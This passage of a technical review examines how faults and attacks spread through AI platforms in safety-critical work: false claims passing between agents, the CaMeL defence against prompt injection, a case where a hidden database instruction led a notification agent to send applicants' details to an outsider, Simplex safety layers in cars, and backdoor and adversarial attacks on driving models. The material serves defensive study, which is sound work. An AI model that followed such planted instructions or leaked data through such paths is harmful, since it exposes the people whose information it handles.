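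A coordinator therefore helped, but much less than it would appear from the last column. It helped most with omissions of something established earlier, which occurred at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% with independent agents. For numerical errors that built up over several steps, the rates were 18.3% and 23.2%. Hybrid teams did worse than either, at 26.4%, because rounding errors passed between the workers. Platforms that calculate drug doses or line ratings could have the same problem, so a fixed formula in ordinary software would be a better check there than another agent.

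The type of task mattered more than how the agents were arranged. A coordinator raised the average score in financial analysis from 0.349 to 0.631, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, a coordinator lowered the score from 0.568 to 0.282. Taking a power line out of service also requires steps in a strict order, so a team of agents may be a poor choice for planning it, though the study did not test this.

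### One false claim in six agent frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested what happens when one agent starts with a false belief. They built teams of three or four agents using six frameworks (software kits for connecting agents). In each team, they gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and counted how many agents then relied on it.

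In five of the six frameworks, every agent did. In the sixth, an average of 89% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but giving an agent that title did not reliably stop the claim.

In teams with a coordinator, the infection rate depended heavily on where the false claim began. The rate was 100% when the claim began with the coordinator. When it began with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in the framework LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. This fits the results from Kim and colleagues, since a coordinator can filter its workers' mistakes but passes its own to everyone. Platform designers should therefore put their strongest independent check on what the coordinator reads and sends.

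These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary error spreads. The notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which developers train models to obey, so it was more like an administrator's configuration error than an agent's mistake. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim into ordinary messages, it seldom reached the final result, except in one setting, where it did in 46.7% of runs. When they made the claim look more credible, it succeeded in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI and 77% to 100% in every other framework. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a coordinator, so the details of how a framework routes messages also matter.

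Some errors fade as agents pass them on. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) tracked unsupported and incorrect claims through chains of three agents. The average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, though factual consistency and answer quality declined slightly. This contradicts the simple chain model, in which errors can only accumulate.

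More capable models may not strengthen this self-correction. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how agents interact, reports that large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that capable models write more persuasive reasons, which makes other agents more likely to defer to them. A wrong first answer could therefore be harder to correct when it is fluently written.

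### When does a false claim grow?

Xie and colleagues also offer a more detailed version of the infection model. An early false claim tends to grow when:

βρ(A) > δ

Here β is the probability that a claim passes along one link in one round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop or correct it. The matrix A records who can read whose messages, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections reinforce each other. In a team of five where everyone reads everyone else's messages, ρ(A) is 4. For such a team, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the left side is 1.48, far above the right.

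The condition does not work for a one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet when Xie and colleagues tested a five-agent chain, a harmless codeword reached 92% of the agents. A favourable value therefore does not show that a chain is safe, and Xie and colleagues call the measure a heuristic that guarantees nothing in real use.

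One defence is a program between the agents that splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on confirmed claims, sends those that contradict the record back to the sender with the evidence, and either labels the rest as uncertain or checks them against outside sources.

| Defence | Runs without the false claim in the final result | Tokens per safe result | Time per safe result |
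|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Claim tracking, fast mode | 89% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Claim tracking, strict mode | 94% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

Blocking suspicious messages was essential. With detection on but blocking off, only 3.1% of runs avoided the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence, so a platform that only logs suspicious messages would have gained almost nothing. A rival filter that blocked too much kept the claim out of 79% of final results but produced a usable and correct result in only 11% of runs.

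The strict mode's delay would matter little for next month's maintenance plan, but an operator who has just lost a power line may not have three and a half minutes to wait. Like the medical knowledge graph, the program is only as reliable as its reference material, which Xie and colleagues built themselves for the tests.

### CaMeL: separate the model that reads from the one that acts

Designers can build the platform so that outside text cannot act as a command, whatever it contains, rather than relying on filters to recognise harmful messages. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent into two models, one that receives only the user's request and decides what to do, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

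Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea in 2025 into a system called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose an engineer asks the system to add the inspection date from a supplier's latest bulletin to the maintenance calendar. The first model writes a short program to open the bulletin, extract the date and save it in the calendar. A separate interpreter then runs the program. The second model reads the bulletin and returns a date, which the interpreter saves without showing it to the first model.

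If the bulletin contains a hidden instruction to email the grid's layout to a stranger, the program cannot carry it out because it has no step that sends email. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which planned branch the program follows, but it cannot add a new one.

The hidden text can still change the date. To limit the damage, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies rules the platform's owner wrote. One rule might allow a date from an outside document into a draft calendar but require an engineer's approval before that date changes a real outage.

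### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

CaMeL stops attacks well in tests, but reports differ on how much it reduces the number of ordinary tasks completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in completed tasks in CaMeL's published evaluation as comparatively modest. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger drop on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks with and without attacks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The figure for CaMeL may be too low, because SecureClaw is a competing system and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison.

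The owner's rules account for much of CaMeL's protection and much of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Before relying on CaMeL, a hospital or grid operator would have to decide, tool by tool, which sources may supply which values.

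CaMeL also offers little protection when the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions. In the same tests with the rules off, two attacks succeeded on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. A maintenance engineer might easily make such a request about a supplier's repair procedure. It is safer to ask the agent to list the steps for an engineer to approve.

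CaMeL's most important gap for safety is that it doesn't stop false content that contains no instruction. If the supplier's bulletin gives the wrong current limit for a switch, CaMeL will correctly extract the number and label its source, then put it where the plan specifies. A rule that accepts data from this supplier would let the wrong limit through, so the platform would still need an independent check, such as against the switch's test certificate.

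Other researchers have tried to check the plan before it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that features of the language make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each plan into a simplified model and examine every path through it. Their software can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a security team disconnects a computer. When a plan breaks a rule, the software sends the offending path back to the planning model to generate a new plan. A grid operator could presumably use the same method to require confirmation that a crew has left before a line goes live again. Using a simplified model sometimes leads the software to reject a safe plan, which is usually acceptable when the work isn't needed within minutes.

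### Why securing each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team of agents can be unsafe even when every agent in it runs CaMeL. They connected a coordinator, an agent that searched a database and an agent that sent notifications, each with its own copy of CaMeL. They put a malicious instruction in the database and asked for a summary of job applicants.

The first two agents correctly handled the instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent followed the hidden instruction and sent the applicants' details to an outsider. Every agent had followed its own rules, but the label marking the text as untrusted was lost when the coordinator passed the summary to the notification agent.

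Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents two channels, one for the coordinator's own instructions and one for data with its labels, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. They tested the fix with five language models on a version of AgentDojo for teams. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

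The drop from 12.9% to 0.2% shows that protecting agents separately is worthwhile. The remaining 0.2% is harder to interpret because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who knew about the missing label could target it. For a safety-critical platform, the existence of this path matters more than how often the benchmark's attacks used it.

### OWASP's entry on cascading failures

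In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for applications built from AI agents. The eighth, ASI08, is cascading failures. Fainstein, in *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, describes this risk as a single fault that spreads across agents and grows into harm to the whole system. The fault can be something a model made up, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or poisoned memory.

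The definition includes both accidents and attacks, which is sensible because the damage can follow the same path in either case. Other entries cover some of the ways a cascade starts or continues, including memory poisoning, insecure messages between agents, and convincing explanations that lead people to approve dangerous actions (Tenable, 2025).

Adversa AI, a security company, says these cascades differ from ordinary software failures for several reasons. Agents can delegate work without waiting for a person, and they can connect to new tools while running. They also exchange ordinary language, so a program cannot reject a bad message as easily as it rejects a number in the wrong format. Two agents that read each other's output can form a loop in which each treats the other's repetition as confirmation.

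The countermeasures in PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* include isolation, temporary credentials, logs that reveal tampering, and circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the one that acts. A software circuit breaker stops traffic when something looks wrong, such as when an agent that normally issues five work orders a day issues 50 in an hour. On the maintenance platform, it would limit a runaway loop, but neither it nor temporary credentials would stop a single work order with the wrong current limit.

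Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in making cascades sound dangerous. The entry is most useful for threat modelling, because it gives analysts a reason to follow a fault past the first agent, but it gives no estimate of how often such faults occur.

### How far do office and coding tests apply to safety-critical work?

None of these experiments involved a working hospital, control room or military unit. Xie and colleagues used tasks in data analysis, mathematics and school-level science, and AgentDojo's tasks resemble office work. AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, comes closest to those settings, but Peters-Gill and colleagues used it only to test how much useful work their protected agents could do. They ran the attacks on AgentDojo.

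The structural findings are the most likely to carry over because they don't depend on whether the agents are booking travel or scheduling repairs to a substation. A coordinator's mistake reaches every worker because they all read its messages, and a label disappears at a boundary because the message has no field for it.

The percentages transfer much less well to real platforms, which use different models, documents and tools, and whose staff may catch errors or approve them too readily. The tests also count all failed tasks equally, although a live line near a repair crew is far more serious than a late calendar entry. Even a 0.2% attack success rate would mean about two successes in 1,000 independent attempts, and a power company may process 1,000 outside documents in a few weeks.

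An operator can measure some of this on a test copy of its own platform. Xie and colleagues used a random codeword to trace how messages spread, and engineers could do the same by putting one into a single agent's output and searching for it in the other agents' output. Repeating this for each agent would show which functions one faulty agent can reach. The engineers should then plant plausible wrong values, such as the limit of 1,800 amperes, and check whether they reach a work order. This second test is needed because a codeword shows only where text travels, and agents may copy the codeword but reject a wrong number, or drop the codeword but accept the number.

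## Driving and flight: partitions and a verified safety layer

Aircraft and cars also run several functions on one computer, and their engineers have two established ways to limit how far a fault spreads. A partition gives each function its own memory and processor time, so that a program that crashes or runs too long doesn't disrupt the others. In the Simplex design, a complex component, such as a neural network, performs the function, and a simpler, verified component can take over from it. This design can contain some dangerous outputs that a partition would let through.

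### Partitions in aircraft computers

Older aircraft had a separate box of electronics for each function. Around the start of this century, manufacturers began to put several functions on shared computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. *On the benchmarking of partitioned real-time systems* (2020) describes ARINC 653, one of the most common standards for such computers. The standard specifies how the operating system keeps the functions apart.

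The operating system can divide a resource by spatial partitioning, which gives each function a fixed part of the resource permanently, or by temporal partitioning, which gives each function the whole resource for part of the time. According to *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021), most partitioned aircraft systems divide memory in space and the processor in time. A program that tries to write outside its own memory region causes an error instead of overwriting another function's data.

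Suppose a computer repeats a 100-millisecond cycle, with 40 milliseconds for the pilots' display, 20 for maintenance records and 40 for a program that recommends fuel-saving routes. If the route program gets stuck in a loop, the operating system still moves on after 40 milliseconds, so the display keeps working. ARINC 653 also requires a health monitor, which can respond to such faults, for example by restarting the partition.

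Engineers can check this arrangement more thoroughly if they set it before the system runs. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) describes the generally accepted solution, which is to give each partition its own address space and allocate shared resources when building the software. Many ARINC 653 systems still allocate resources while running, so engineers find out late whether the isolation holds.

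With good isolation, engineers need fewer tests of how the functions affect one another. They must verify the isolation very rigorously because the reduced testing depends on it. The operating system that enforces the isolation is shared, and an attacker who controlled it could presumably reach every partition.

### Shared caches and memory buses

A single-core processor runs only one partition at a time. A multicore processor can run two at once, but they may share a memory bus and a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data), so one partition's traffic can delay the other's. Engineers call these shared paths interference channels.

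In the example above, suppose the display normally needs 30 of its 40 milliseconds. If traffic from another core makes its work take 50% longer, it needs 45 milliseconds and misses its deadline, even though no function has exceeded its time slot or accessed another's memory.

AI can add to the problem because accelerators, the specialised chips that run neural networks, move large amounts of data directly to and from memory. Benz (2026), in *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy*, presents a hardware extension that restores the performance of time-critical programs when accelerators compete with them for memory. Another remedy is to share less memory. *Cross-platform graphics subsystem for an ARINC 653-compatible real-time operating system* (2021) describes JetOS, an operating system that can run independent copies of itself on different cores with little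 shared memory. The paper explains that developers seldom used ARINC 653's multicore support because they worried about interference.

An attacker who controlled the route program might deliberately create memory traffic to slow the display. This is an inference from how interference works, but it justifies testing timing under the heaviest traffic a partition could generate, not only its normal traffic.

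### A wrong value in a permitted channel

Functions in different partitions still have to exchange data, and ARINC 653 provides channels for this. The channels control which partitions can send data to which others, but they do not check whether the data are correct.

Suppose a loading function records an aircraft's weight as 62 tonnes instead of 72 and sends the number to the function that calculates take-off speed. The number arrives on time, in the right format and within the plausible range. The calculated speed is too low, even though both partitions have worked as designed. The graphics system in JetOS has a similar limit. Each application draws its image in its own block of memory, which the display server can read but not change. The server therefore cannot corrupt the image, but it will display one that the application drew incorrectly.

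Separate partitions would also not stop a shared AI model's wrong weight estimate from reaching both the take-off and fuel functions. Sensors in the landing gear could provide an independent check on the weight.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha (2001) questioned the widely held belief that diverse software is robust, which Knight and Leveson's results from 27 programs had already given reason to doubt. He presented an approach based on "using simplicity to control complexity".

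*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the design's three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal work but is not guaranteed to be safe. A simple, safe controller can stop the machine or keep it stable, and a monitor decides which controller is in charge. The high-performance controller could be a neural network or, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a human pilot. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the safe controller, but they do not have to prove that the high-performance controller is correct.

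The monitor must switch to the safe controller while the system is still in what *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a recoverable state, meaning that the safe controller can keep the system safe from that point on. A car five metres from a wall at 100 km/h is no longer in such a state, because braking cannot prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to switch early enough to allow for how much can change before its next check.

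Simplex can also protect against some attacks. *S3A* (2012) uses it against malware that has infected the complex controller, with a monitor that watches the computer's behaviour as well as the physical machine. It also describes a version that puts the monitor and the safe controller on a separate chip. This matters because the guarantee fails if an operating-system fault crashes either of them, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. Partitions can protect the monitor from a faulty application, but not from a failure of the operating system itself.

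### When does the car have to brake?

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that its neural network has missed. The safe controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so the braking distance is:

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, which adds 4 metres to the stopping distance. The monitor checks the road twice a second, and the car travels 10 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to brake at any check where the obstacle is less than 54 metres away.

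If it finds the obstacle at 50 metres but waits for one more check, the distance shrinks to 40 metres, and then to 36 before the brakes respond. The car hits the obstacle at:

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 36) ≈ 6.3 metres per second

That is about 23 km/h, even though the car braked as hard as the design allows.

### Synergistic Simplex and its graph of faults

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design for self-driving cars called Perception Simplex. Machine learning drives the car, while a verified safety layer checks for obstacles using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the machine-learning layer misses a critical obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

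The safety layer uses a geometric method that is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x when:

y ≥ kx + b

The values of k and b depend on the sensor and the software. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.3 metres for b, the guarantee for an obstacle 0.7 metres high extends to 40 metres. The car in the braking example needs 54 metres to stop, so it would have to slow to about 60 km/h for the guarantee to apply.

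Perception Simplex often stops the vehicle unnecessarily. Its safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a car parked in the next lane. The machine-learning layer detects lanes, but Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards for cars and aircraft software prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learning output. They set out to show when the safety layer could use such output and preserve its guarantee.

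They represent the car's software as a graph in which each function is a point. An arrow from one function to another means that an error in the first can cause an error in the second, with some probability. The lane finder and the obstacle detector both have arrows to the planner, which chooses the car's path. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the planner fail, and f₂ the probability that an obstacle error does. If both functions are wrong and there is no safety layer, the planner fails with probability:

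f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

Perception Simplex stops the obstacle error, which leaves f₁. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer also reads the lanes, so a lane error can make the safety layer fail, with probability f₃. If both functions are wrong, the planner's probability of failure becomes:

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

The table gives the results for invented values of 0.5 for f₁, 0.8 for f₂ and 0.5 for f₃.

| What is wrong | No safety layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
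|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obstacle detection only | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The formal guarantee covers an error in obstacle detection alone. Synergistic Simplex keeps this guarantee because the lane finder and the obstacle detector are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions. The safety layer may not use output from a function upstream of the detector, such as software that prepares the sensor data, because an error there could corrupt the output of both the detector and the safety layer that checks it. Bansal and colleagues also exclude functions downstream of the detector, because using them would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

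When both functions are wrong, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal and note that neither design guarantees safety in that case. How much the increase matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. The definition of independence allows two functions to share a source, as long as neither feeds the other, so it does not establish that rate. In the test car, both outputs come from one end-to-end driving model, TransFuser++, which uses the same cameras and lidar for both.

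A disturbance in a shared part of that model could therefore hide an obstacle and shift the lanes at the same time. The safety layer might then detect the obstacle but place it in the wrong lane and fail to brake, whereas Perception Simplex would have stopped the car. This is an inference from the graph, and the experiments did not test it.

### What the driving tests found

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, on roads without traffic, in daylight and clear weather. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. The new safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. They ran each design 10 times with an obstacle in the car's lane and 10 times with one in an adjacent lane.

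| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

Both safety layers prevented every collision, but when the obstacle was in the car's lane, they left the car stopped in front of it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car didn't hit it under any design. Lane information let the car finish seven of these routes instead of one, although the car took longer than it did with machine learning alone.

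Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, because a design with a one-in-five chance of crashing on each run would still pass all ten about 11% of the time. The main reason for confidence is the proof, which applies only when its assumptions hold.

The safety layer can also send the planner an obstacle's location and request a new path before it brakes. TransFuser++ cannot accept such requests, so Bansal and colleagues tested this part with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs (74%). They have not yet tested both directions of communication in one driving system.

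### One network for detection, mapping and planning

Most automated driving software is modular, with separate programs for tasks such as perception and planning. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues explain in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) that fixed interfaces let engineers verify and update each program separately. Researchers are also developing single networks for the whole job. One such network, presented in *UniLION* (2025), detects and tracks objects, maps the road, estimates which space is occupied, predicts how other road users will move and plans the car's path.

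The first part of such a network, the backbone, turns sensor data into features that the later parts use for each task. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) measured how an attack on one task affects another task that uses the same type of backbone. The tests used 1,000 road images and 11 models. Six models draw boxes around objects, and the other five also mark each object's exact outline, which is called segmentation. The simulated attacker knew everything about one model and changed each colour value in an image by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

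The table gives results for four of the models, two with a ResNet-50 backbone and two with a Swin-T backbone. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how accurately a model finds and labels objects and has a maximum of 100.

| Model | No attack | Attack on ResNet-50 box detector | Attack on ResNet-50 segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box detector, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 8.8 |
| Segmentation, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
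| Box detector, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Segmentation, Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

The attack on the box detector also ruined segmentation when both models had the same type of backbone, but segmentation kept about 45% of its score when the backbones differed. Chen and colleagues used a separate model for each task, so they didn't test a single network with a shared backbone. An attack could do more damage there, because every task would receive the same distorted features. The results are a good reason to give a function and its check different types of backbone.

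Chen and colleagues also used disagreement between the two tasks as a warning. Their consistency score is twice the number of matching objects, divided by the total number the two models detect. If one model detects 10 objects and the other 8, and 6 of them match, the score is 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. If an attack makes the first model detect 40 objects while the second still detects 8, and 2 match, the score falls to 4 ÷ 48, or 0.08.

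The warning scored up to 99.9% at separating attacked images from clean ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. However, the attacker targeted one model at a time and did not try to keep the two models' answers consistent. A warning also shows only that something is wrong, not where the real obstacles are, so the car still needs a safe way to respond.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an attack that used a flashlight and patches with misleading patterns to disturb the cameras of a multi-task, end-to-end driving model. The model's mapping score fell from 50.8% to 19.4%, and its planned path became less accurate. The attack did not affect lidar, so a lidar-based safety layer could still detect obstacles. But Synergistic Simplex takes its lane data from the machine-learning layer, so a false map might make it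 treat a dangerous obstacle as harmless, although nobody has tested this attack against it.

Keeping the planning software secret may offer limited protection. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that requires access to a model's Transformer (a common type of neural network) backbone, but not to the parts that plan the path. A manufacturer that built its system on a public backbone could therefore be exposed even if it kept the rest secret.

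An attacker could also alter the model before the manufacturer installs it. *BadDreamer* (2026) gives the example of a backdoor that removes an oncoming delivery rider from a model's prediction of the scene. The attacker leaves the planning module unchanged, but the module receives a prediction of a clear road and plans a path towards the rider.

A replacement planner still depends on the shared network. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) connected a conventional planner to UniAD, another end-to-end model. In simulations with a stationary car in the way, the average driving score rose from 26.6 with UniAD's own planner to 45.4 with the conventional one. But the conventional planner relied on UniAD's predictions of where the road was, which often missed the branch that the route took.

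Some newer driving models also explain their decisions in words. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of one such model, Alpamayo. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of cases on the first version and 48% on the second. Separate attacks on the meaning of the explanation succeeded in 48% to 62% of cases on the first and 40% to 44% on the second. A person who judged the car's plan by its explanation could therefore be misled.

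### Hazards outside the guarantee

A safety layer protects only against the hazards its designers chose. The Synergistic Simplex guarantee covers stationary obstacles and vehicles moving away from the car, which leave more room to stop. It does not cover an oncoming rider like the one in *BadDreamer*, or a car that drifts out of its lane. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

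A shared sensor can also cause both layers to fail. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design in which both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data. Bansal and colleagues assume that every sensor works correctly. If an attacker made the lidar report an empty road, the verified software would correctly process false data and let the car continue. Although independent of the AI model, the safety layer would still rely on the same data. A radar with its own connection to the safety layer would reduce this risk, though heavy rain or a shared power supply might affect both sensors.

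The fault graph may become less accurate as driving software develops, because it has no loops and Ullrich and colleagues describe growing two-way dependence between perception, prediction and planning. They warn that circular reasoning could then cause bad behaviour even when each value passed between programs is permissible. For example, a planner might direct the perception program to examine one part of the road, and so keep it from finding an obstacle elsewhere that would have changed the plan.

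Switching between controllers can also cause harm. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, which are sensitive to small changes in control. It proposes blending the two controllers' outputs instead of switching abruptly. Blending smooths the transition but gives the unverified controller some influence for longer.

Simplex is hardest to apply to decision support that has no simple safe action. A car can usually stop, but a hospital cannot make a patient safe by withholding all treatment advice. Even a shutdown that keeps people safe can be very disruptive, as in the British flight-planning failure of 2023. A verified program may still help by enforcing a narrower rule, such as blocking any dose above a fixed maximum, but it would not detect a dose that was too low or a drug that was wrong for the patient.

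### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Some decision support does have an independent safe action. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a closed space, AI models estimate the leak rate and predict how the gas will spread, so operators can act early. A conventional controller stops the refuelling once the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, whatever the models predict.

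Flehmig and colleagues classified this design using ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems. The report defines six usage levels. At level A1, AI is part of a safety system and makes decisions automatically. At level A2, AI is part of a safety system but does not make automatic decisions. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, AI is separate enough from the safety function to have no effect on it.

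The hydrogen system is at level D because the shutdown does not depend on the AI. However, the AI and the shutdown use the same sensors, so a false low reading could both mislead the operators and keep the shutdown from starting. A reassuring forecast might also lead an operator to delay acting, leaving the automatic shutdown as the last protection. The level therefore describes how the AI relates to the shutdown, not how safe the whole installation is.

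The technical report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards only partly cover class II, and no existing techniques are sufficient for class III. A shared platform complicates classification because one model may serve functions at different usage levels. It might write maintenance summaries at level D and help control a safety system at level A1. An update intended for the summaries would then need the much stricter checks that the safety system requires.

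ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests three designs for tolerating AI errors: a backup without AI, a supervisor that limits the AI to safe actions, and several AI models whose outputs the system combines or puts to a vote. The backup and the supervisor resemble Simplex. Voting is weaker when the models make the same mistakes.

The report is guidance rather than a standard, and Flehmig and colleagues note that it leaves gaps without recommendations. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft when they wrote in 2026.

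The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. Engineers normally trace aircraft software back to written requirements, but a neural network's behaviour comes largely from its training data. Certification therefore has to cover how engineers chose and checked the data as well as how they wrote the code.

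## Security standards: what they require on separation and checking

Aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before their software is used in flight. Water companies and grid operators have more freedom to connect AI to equipment that is already running, and most of the guidance for them is voluntary. One voluntary document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, deals specifically with operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

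### The four principles of the joint guidance

The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. It sorts their uses by the Purdue model, a common scheme that runs from sensors and motors at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models usually work close to the equipment, at levels 0 to 3, while language models usually work in office networks, sometimes with data exported from OT. A shared platform can span these levels, because one data store may supply both a model that predicts pump failures and an assistant that writes reports.

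Under the principle "Understand AI", operators should learn the risks, check how the supplier developed the system and train their staff. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place helps an attacker plan more precise damage, and lists "cascading compromise" among the possible results of an attack. Staff may also forget how to run equipment by hand. CISA suggests teaching them to check the AI's output against vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. These checks are independent as long as the readings do not reach staff through the AI platform.

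"Consider AI Use in the OT Domain" calls for checking whether an established tool would do the job. CISA illustrates this with a fictional plan for a model that would predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The only risk the plan lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous error, missing a failing generator, and any effect on other functions that use the prediction. An operator who copied the plan would start with an incomplete threat model.

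"Establish AI Governance and Assurance Frameworks" covers responsibilities, audits and testing. CISA recommends that operators test the AI on test equipment first, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in production. It also recommends adding AI-specific attacks to threat models using ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks from the American research organisation MITRE.

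The last principle is to embed oversight and failsafe practices. Operators should list their AI components and everything that relies on them, log inputs and outputs, and be able to work without the AI. The list of components and dependencies is the closest CISA comes to asking how one function's error affects another. It would show which functions depend on the same model, but CISA does not ask operators to trace a particular fault through them.

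### Data flows, decisions, fallback and suppliers

CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data to the AI, directly or through an intermediary, so that the AI needs no permanent access to the OT network. When data must reach the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfers and audited staging buffers, which are intermediate stores that staff can inspect.

Pushing data gives weaker protection than a truly one-way link. If an OT server opens an ordinary network connection to send readings, the receiving computer sends acknowledgements back, and an attacker might exploit a flaw in the software that handles them. A data diode is hardware with only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can return through it.

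CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI can invent plausible but false information. Read literally, this does not cover a language model that advises a person who then makes the decision. CISA warns elsewhere that false information given to decision makers can lead to unsafe conditions, but it does not distinguish acceptable from unacceptable advice.

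CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. When the AI only makes recommendations, operators can use their existing change-approval process to review them. Operators should also know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps a day, two of which are failing. If it catches both but also flags 1% of the healthy pumps, about 10 of its 12 alarms are false.

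CISA says operators should set thresholds at which a process falls back to conventional automation or manual control, but it leaves the values to them. Their safety and incident procedures should also cover AI failures and ways to bypass or replace the AI.

The guidance places no legal duties on suppliers. It advises operators to demand the following in contracts:

- details of the AI features in a product, a list of its software components and the location where the supplier hosts the models
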